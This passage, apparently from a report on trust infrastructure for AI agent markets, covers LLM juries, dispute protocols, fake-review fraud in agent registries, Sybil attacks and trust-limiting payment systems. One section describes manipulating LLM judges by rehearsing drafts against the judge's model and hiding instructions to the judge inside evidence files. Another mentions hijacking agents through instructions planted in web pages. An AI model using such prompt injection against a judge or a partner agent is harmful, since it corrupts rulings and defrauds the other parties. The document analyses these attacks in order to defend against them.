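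In a second test, the models read only the rules of a bet and predicted whether anyone would dispute it. Half of the 1,098 bets had led to disputes, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57 percent of the time and DeepSeek V3.1 54 percent, while Qwen Max and GPT-4o did worse than guessing. Claude identified only a third of the disputed bets. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mostly from events and conflicting reports, which can't be seen in the rules. At least with these models, agents could not reliably predict from a contract's wording whether it would need an arbitrator.

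### Internet Court and the Legal Context Protocol

Internet Court, a 2026 project, offers part of a dispute system for agents. Agents create a contract with a statement to judge, such as "the data set contains no duplicates", guidelines for judging it, and a definition of the evidence each side may submit. If both sides agree on the outcome, the contract settles immediately. Otherwise, a jury of AI models on the GenLayer network judges the statement true, false or undetermined.

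The contracts in the version that Internet Court (2026) published in March run on Base Sepolia, a network for testing blockchain software without real money. According to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026), a consortium of 27 companies launched Internet Court in July as an open standard. The standard is meant to let agents make a deal, hold the money in escrow and settle disagreements within one framework. A launch with many partners does not show that the juries decide well, and a test network can't show whether people would trust them with large sums.

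The Legal Context Protocol covers a step before arbitration, recording what the parties agreed. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private arbitration provider, launched it in June 2026 with the company Integra Ledger and contributors such as Google and IBM. According to the AAA's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, before committing to a purchase, an agent downloads the seller's terms and computes their digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If the code matches the one in the seller's quote and the terms are acceptable, the payment record stores the code, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. In a dispute, either side can then show which terms applied without relying on the other's records.

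The draft specification, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard*, only requires a company to publish a small file with the web address of its terms. Fingerprints, signed acceptance and a method for resolving disputes are optional. The protocol therefore doesn't guarantee that the parties have an arbitrator, and the AAA notes that it doesn't make agreements enforceable either.

The specification, a reference implementation and examples were available at launch, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026). The move to a neutral foundation was still planned. The AAA also offers an AI Arbitrator for some two-party commercial disputes that rely only on documents. The software analyses the submissions, and a human arbitrator makes the award (American Arbitration Association, *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*).

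### Shared errors among LLM judges

In CoinDesk's *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, Albert Castellana Lluís, whose team is building the GenLayer network, describes multiple AIs that reach agreement on subjective decisions as a judge would. Condorcet's jury theorem gives a reason to use many judges. If each judge is right more than half the time and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows.

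LLMs may not err independently, because they learn from similar data and some are versions of the same model. Suppose every judge is right 80 percent of the time. The middle column below assumes independent errors. The last column assumes that all the judges make the same mistake in one case out of ten and otherwise err independently.

| Judges | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, some shared errors |
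|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 11 | 99% | 90% |
| 95 | almost 100% | 90% |

When judges share errors, expanding the jury beyond five barely improves accuracy. Larger juries can also be less accurate in cases that mislead most judges. If each judge has only a 40 percent chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32 percent of the time and a majority of 11 only 25 percent.

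The Polymarket test shows why repeated votes by one model are not enough. Qwen Max gave the same answer three times in 249 cases but matched the official outcome in only 231, so it consistently disagreed with the outcome in at least 18. A mixed panel might do better. DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen Max and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each disagreed with the outcome in 27 to 31 cases. If no two of them did so in the same case, a majority of the three would have matched every outcome. If their disagreements overlapped almost completely, the panel would have gained almost nothing. Wen and colleagues do not report the overlap. A dispute service could measure it on old cases before choosing its judges, and could send appeals to people or to a different kind of model.

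### Persuading the judge

Parties to a dispute write the evidence that the judge reads, and they may be able to practise on the same model. If a weak case would win with one wording in 20, a party with access to the judge's model can test drafts until one works, which would take about 20 attempts on average. Some judges also give different answers to the same case. GPT-4o did so in 36 percent of Polymarket cases, so a party that could file the same complaint repeatedly would sometimes win by luck.

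A party could also hide instructions to the judge in a file it submits as evidence. Drawing judges at random, as Stone proposes, makes rehearsal harder if the pool contains many different models. Limiting the judge to specific questions and fixed types of evidence leaves less room for rhetoric. The safest approach is to let ordinary programs decide whatever they can, as the enforcement system in *Institutional AI* does.

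The judge should also let each side answer the other's evidence. Otherwise it may mistake the more fluent account for the more accurate one. Agoran's judging agent had trouble telling disagreeable messages from malicious ones, even though the senders were not trying to influence its verdict.

### Carrying out a ruling

A ruling has an effect only if someone can carry it out. Escrow makes this simple, but only for the amount held. If the buyer of a $400 data set loses $5,000 because of its errors, a full refund still leaves $4,600 uncovered. Escrow also doesn't help if the harm can't be undone, for instance if an agent has published confidential data.

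For larger claims, the winner may have to go to court. Arbitration clauses like those the AAA recommends let courts enter a judgment on the arbitrator's award. Stone designed the draft with American arbitration law in mind but leaves open whether a particular agreement would hold up, which may be harder to predict when no human made the award. Some designs leave compliance to the parties. In an expired draft protocol on the website of the IETF (2025), an internet standards body, a dispute service issues signed awards and relies on the parties to follow them, though the loser might ignore the award.

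Small purchases may not be worth disputing. Stone's lowest fee is $1, so nobody would file a complaint about a 50-cent purchase, and the draft offers no dispute procedure for instant transactions in its lowest tier. A buyer's agent can still refuse to deal with a dishonest seller again and warn others. But small losses can add up if the seller has thousands of customers and none of them loses enough to complain.

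## Identities that records can attach to

Credit, trust scores and sanctions assume that whoever acts under a name today also acted under it before. An operator can break this assumption in two ways. In whitewashing, it drops an identity with a bad record and starts again under a new one. In a Sybil attack, it poses as many separate agents, which can praise each other, outvote honest reviewers or enter the same lottery several times. Both are easy because an operator can start another copy of an agent in seconds.

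### What a new name has to cost

Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with δ as the chance of another round. Suppose everyone refuses a defector for ever, but nobody recognises it under a new name, which costs *c*. An agent gains 1 by defecting once, and it has to pay *c* only if there is another round. Cooperation therefore pays only if δ × *c* is at least 1, or

c ≥ 1/δ.

If δ is 0.8, a new name has to cost at least 1.25 to deter defection. A cooperator expects to earn 10 in total, while an agent that defects every time expects 15 if names are free. If a new name costs 1, the defector earns 3 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for an expected total of 11. An excluded agent can return by paying the price *c* for a new name, so permanent exclusion amounts to a fine of *c*. If partners notice only half of all defections, the price has to double to 2.5.

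Honest newcomers also have to pay for a name. The table compares the lowest price that deters defection with an honest agent's expected total earnings.

| Chance of another round | Lowest price of a name | Honest agent's expected earnings | Share that the price takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 20 | 6% |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 10 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2.50 | 3.33 | 75% |

The price is highest where agents expect the fewest rounds, so it weighs most on those that come for a short job.

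If names are free, a community can instead have newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick (2001) describe this convention in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In the example, an established agent could defect against each newcomer once while the newcomer cooperates. The newcomer then gets 0 instead of 2, and this loss is enough to deter defection when δ is 0.8. But the established agent gains only 1, so the pair loses 1 for every newcomer, honest or not.

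Friedman and Resnick consider a large population whose members meet at random, have finite lives, can change their identities and sometimes make mistakes. They prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers must accept poor treatment from members with good reputations. This treatment wastes chances to cooperate with honest newcomers. An entry fee avoids some of the waste because the money can go into a shared budget, but it keeps out honest agents that have no money yet.

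### ERC-8004: cheap names and cheap reviews

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain together. It went live on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Its authors come from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*. The standard defines three registries:

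- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token with a link to a file that describes the agent and its services. The owner can transfer the token to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores scores from clients, with tags for what each score measures. An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but any other account can, without showing that it has ever dealt with the agent.
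- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a validator might repeat the work and stake money on its verdict.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and review on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in use on any of the three.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
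|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers in suspect groups | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left once suspects are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

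Most registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent do not link to any file. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 530,266 registrations across 16 blockchains by September 2026, but the low shares in the table suggest that there are far fewer working agents.

Reviews are no better as evidence. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 accounts wrote an average of 387 reviews each. On every chain, at least 98.7 percent of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The scores also use different scales, some from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and several hundred on Base record an agent's revenue.

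The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme score can move it anywhere. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single score of about −155,000 would bring that average down to 0. Limiting scores to 100 only slows an attacker down. To raise an average of *m* over *n* reviews to a target *t*, the attacker needs

n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with four reviews averaging 85 needs two to reach 90. Among agents with scores on a 100-point scale, the typical one below 90 needs only one, which costs between $0.0027 and $0.055. On Base, agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, about 259 times the cost of a review there.

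The researchers looked for suspect groups by tracing where each reviewer's account got its first money and grouping accounts with a common source. A shared source is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because a company or an exchange may fund many accounts for unrelated users. The method also misses attackers who fund each account separately. Among agents that also had other reviews, the suspect reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The study doesn't test whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

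Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with a median or trimmed mean, tying each review to a verifiable payment, and limiting the influence of each principal instead of each account. The limit on principals is essential because the other measures are weak without it. A median resists false scores only while they are in the minority, but suspect accounts wrote 93 percent of the reviews on Base and 96 percent on BNB Smart Chain. If proof of payment is required, an operator can pay its own accounts and lose only the transaction fees.

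### An agent as a bundle of replaceable parts

Even when a name is costly to obtain, the good record attached to it may describe an agent that no longer exists. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) argues that reputation cannot work for LLM agents as it does for people. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory, a set of tools and the software that connects them. Its operator can quickly replace any of these and keep the name.

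Hu and colleagues describe three ways to exploit this. An operator can build up a good record and then switch to a cheaper or malicious model. It can abandon a bad record and start a fresh copy of the same agent. Or it can imitate a trusted agent to benefit from its good name, for instance by training a model on that agent's answers. Agents can also build trust much faster than people. An agent could do thousands of small jobs in a few hours, then cheat on a large one.

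The second half of the argument concerns sanctions. A person who loses customers remembers it and has reason to change. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent can keep a lesson only in its context or in an external memory that the operator can erase. An agent told in a prompt that it has been in "jail" for misconduct may write that it regrets what it did, but resetting the context erases that statement. Hu and colleagues conclude that governance should rely on preventive limits and monitoring rather than reputation.

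Their case is stronger on continuity than on sanctions. Deterrence requires whoever makes the decision to consider the likely consequences, but the agent need not suffer or remember past penalties. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, the reasoning models never helped strangers without gossip but often did when their reputations were at stake. An agent can therefore respond to a sanction it reads about in its prompt, but its operator writes the prompt and can remove that motive.

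Hu and colleagues object that the agents in RepuNet, the system in which agents chose their partners by reputation, kept the same identities and configurations and faced no adversaries. This is a fair limit on the result, but those conditions may well hold inside a company that controls its agents' settings. Reputation could work there even if it fails on the open internet.

### Binding records to the principal

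The record could instead attach to the principal, who persists when the agent's parts change and loses money when partners refuse to deal. The principal then has a reason to test a new model before using it. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services with identifiable operators. They explain corporate reputation the same way, since a company has no body but its owners and managers bear the consequences.

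*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a technical form of this link. The principal signs a statement of what the agent may do, how much it may spend and when that authority expires. Partners can check the signature before they deal with the agent and reject an agent that exceeds its authority, and the principal can't deny having sent it. The proposal also requires collateral to be committed in advance.

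Binding agents' identities to their principal makes sanctions much heavier. Suppose a principal runs ten agents that each earn 2 a round, and one of them gains 1 by defecting. If partners refuse only that agent for a round, the principal loses 2. If they refuse all ten, it loses 20, which deters defection even if the chance of another round is only 1 in 20. But the same rule punishes accidents harshly. If each agent fails by accident once in 20 rounds, at least one of the ten fails in 40 percent of rounds. Partners should therefore judge a large principal by its failure rate rather than a single failure.

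A principal's record is also weak evidence about a model it started using yesterday. Hu and colleagues discuss addressing this by tying the identity to the exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets the record. They acknowledge that it is hard to decide which changes should count. If every change counted, an agent whose memory changes after each job would never build a record. A workable compromise might be to keep one record for the principal and a separate one for each major version of the agent, and to start every new version on small jobs.

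The configuration is also difficult to check. A digital fingerprint of a model shows which model the operator declared, but not which one is answering. Ramil and colleagues add a behavioural check that compares the agent's performance over time with what the declared model should produce. This check could miss an operator that swaps models only for a few valuable jobs. No check on the principal protects a partner if an attacker takes over an honest principal's agent with instructions hidden in a web page.

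Principals can also replace their identities. If setting up a new company costs 100 and victims can't reach the owner's other assets, a new identity costs 100. With δ at 0.8, that cost deters frauds that gain up to 80, but not larger ones.

Hu and colleagues also note that responsibility becomes harder to assign along chains of delegation. If a buyer's agent hires a second agent, which hires a third, the first principal may take the blame for a failure it could neither see nor prevent. Some agents have no principal at all, such as abandoned programs that keep running or agents that control their own money. Hu and colleagues expect both cases to become more common. Contracts could pass liability down a chain, as they do between human subcontractors. An agent without a principal is harder to penalise, but partners can refuse to deal with it unless it has put up a deposit.

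### Deposits

A staked deposit is money that an agent or its principal hands over in advance and forfeits for proven misconduct. In the example with δ at 0.8, a new name had to cost 1.25, but a deposit needs to exceed only 1, because a defector loses it whether or not there is another round. Honest agents get the deposit back when they leave, so they lose only the use of the money until then.

The weakness is that defection must be proven before the deposit is forfeited. As with fines, the deposit has to be larger if an arbiter misses some defections or makes mistakes. Deposits are least useful against fake praise, because a false review is hard to prove when the reviewer did pay for a job. An attacker with 100 accounts may have to tie up 100 deposits, but it gets them back if nobody catches it.

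Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make Sybil attacks unprofitable. They object that deposits replace reputation with economic regulation and do not show whether an agent is still the same underneath. A partner may not mind if the deposit covers its loss. If a job is worth far more than the agent can deposit, the partner still needs a reason to trust the agent.

### AgentValve: limiting all of an attacker's identities together

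*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits how much honest buyers can lose to all fake identities combined, rather than trying to detect them. The system records how much trust, measured in money, each agent extends to particular others. It can split a payment across several routes, but the payment can go ahead only if the links of trust from the buyer to the seller have enough room for the full amount.

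Suppose two honest agents each extend trust of 10 to an attacker. The attacker creates four fake sellers and sets the trust between its own identities at 1,000. Every route from an honest buyer to a fake seller has to pass through one of the two links from the honest agents to the attacker, so honest buyers can have at most 20 at risk at any moment, no matter how many fake sellers the attacker creates.

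Each payment reserves trust until the buyer reviews it or the review deadline passes. If a buyer pays 5, the system transfers the money to the seller and reserves 5 on every link of the route. A good review releases the reserved trust and adds a direct link of 5 from buyer to seller. A neutral review, or none before the deadline, only releases the reserved trust. A bad review deletes the reserved trust permanently. The system limits losses but does not refund the buyer.

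A new seller can get its first trust from a "TrustRoot", an agent the design assumes is honest, by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the trust it receives. A seller that pays 5 and immediately cheats buyers out of 5 gains nothing. But if it first does an honest job for 5, the buyer's good review adds another 5 of trust, and the seller can then cheat buyers out of up to 10.

Hu and colleagues cite a proof that no useful reputation score can withstand Sybil attacks if it treats all identities alike. AgentValve avoids this problem by measuring trust from each buyer's position, so endorsements from identities with no link to the buyer don't count, however many there are.

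In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed at the fixed limit. When the researchers instead based the limit on the number or value of good reviews, it grew in proportion to the number of identities, reaching 10,000 times its starting level. This result follows from the design, so the tests mainly confirm that the software does what the proof requires.

The system also rejects many honest payments. Zhang and colleagues built a trust network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions, and denser artificial networks of up to 8,192 agents. They requested 100 payments in each network, varying how many links a route could have and how many routes a payment could be split across. The table shows how many went through.

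| Limits | Ethereum-based network | Largest artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links, 1 route | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links, 4 routes | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links, 8 routes | 50% | 100% |

In the Ethereum-based network, 44 percent of the payments would have failed whatever the limits, because there was too little trust between buyer and seller. Longer routes let more payments through but make another attack more damaging. A malicious buyer can pay honest sellers to gain trust, then leave bad reviews that destroy trust between honest agents. For each unit it pays, it can destroy up to one unit of trust on every link after the first, which is up to 5 units if routes can have six links.

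Approving a payment over a single link costs about $0.04 to $0.21. Most payments should need only one link, since 87 percent of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties that had dealt with each other before. The fee is small for a purchase of $10 but rules out many purchases of a few cents.

Zhang and colleagues say the limit applies to what is at risk at one moment, not to losses over time. If buyers do not notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the seller can cheat again. An attacker can also block honest buyers by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass. The tests used replayed and simulated payments without LLM agents, so they don't show how well such agents would judge the work they review.

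### When agents see each other's identity

A system needs to identify its agents, but the agents may cooperate better if they know less about those identities. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families into groups with a shared goal. In one game, at least three quarters of the agents had to vote for the same leader. In the other, they had to agree repeatedly on a member to remove. No agent gained by favouring its own family.

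When the prompts named each agent's model family, the groups split into factions by family. Their average success rate fell from 96 to 81 percent, and they used 30 percent more rounds and 55 percent more tokens. In the removal game with 12 agents, labelled groups succeeded 61 percent as often as unlabelled ones. On hard science questions, where the elected leader's answer counted as the group's, labelled groups were right about a tenth less often.

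The labels, rather than real differences between the models, caused the agents to split into factions. When Del Giudice and colleagues shuffled the model family names so that every agent had a false one, the factions followed the false names. Colour labels such as teal and coral also produced factions. Factions formed in all 24 combinations of game, group size and family mix where agents saw true or shuffled family names, and in none of the 12 without labels.

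This seems at odds with Chen's experiment, in which group labels mattered much less once agents could keep points for themselves. But in these games, an agent lost nothing directly by favouring its own family, because the whole group succeeded or failed together. The models were also small and open-weight, so stronger models may be less susceptible.

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend that the program coordinating the agents keep their identities for routing and auditing but leave them out of the prompts. Reputation is compatible with this, since agents without family labels still voted for particular members and so could tell each other apart. A system could therefore show an agent its partner's pseudonym and relevant record while hiding the partner's model, developer and principal. The experiment did not test whether visible trust scores would also create factions, for instance between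 agents with high and low scores.

### Privacy and control of the registry

Binding records to principals also exposes the principals' dealings. If the records are public, a competitor can see which suppliers a company's agents use and how often. A registry can reduce this risk by publishing only pseudonyms and revealing a principal's name only if an arbiter rules against that principal. But then the registry holds a list of everyone's dealings, which someone could steal or misuse.

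Blind signatures are a cryptographic alternative. An issuer checks that a principal has not yet received a pseudonym for a given market, then signs one without seeing it. The principal can't get a second pseudonym in that market, and nobody, including the issuer, can link the pseudonym to its owner. This prevents whitewashing and Sybil attacks without a public list of names, as long as the issuer does its checks properly. But victims can't sue an owner they can't identify, so compensation has to come from a deposit.

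Ramil and colleagues argue against relying on a central issuer to check agents' identities, because agents multiply and disappear too quickly and work across platforms that don't trust each other. They prefer identifiers that agents generate from their own cryptographic keys. These prove that the same key-holder has returned, but anyone can generate as many as they like. Limiting their number requires tying each one to something scarce, such as money, a verified principal or the trust of established agents.

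Whoever controls that scarce thing has power over the market. A single registry could exclude a rival's agents or mistakenly shut an honest agent out of all work. AgentValve has no central operator approving payments, but its TrustRoots decide who gets the first trust, and its guarantees depend on their honesty. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that in open environments no central party has the standing to issue identities. It also warns that agents could capture the registries meant to verify them.

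Having several registries limits the power of each, but it lets offenders move from one to another. Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains, so users of one blockchain get little warning of an agent's bad record on another. Registries could share their exclusions, but then a mistake by one would exclude an agent from all of them. Sharing the evidence instead would let each registry reach its own decision, and an agent wrongly excluded by one could still find work through another.
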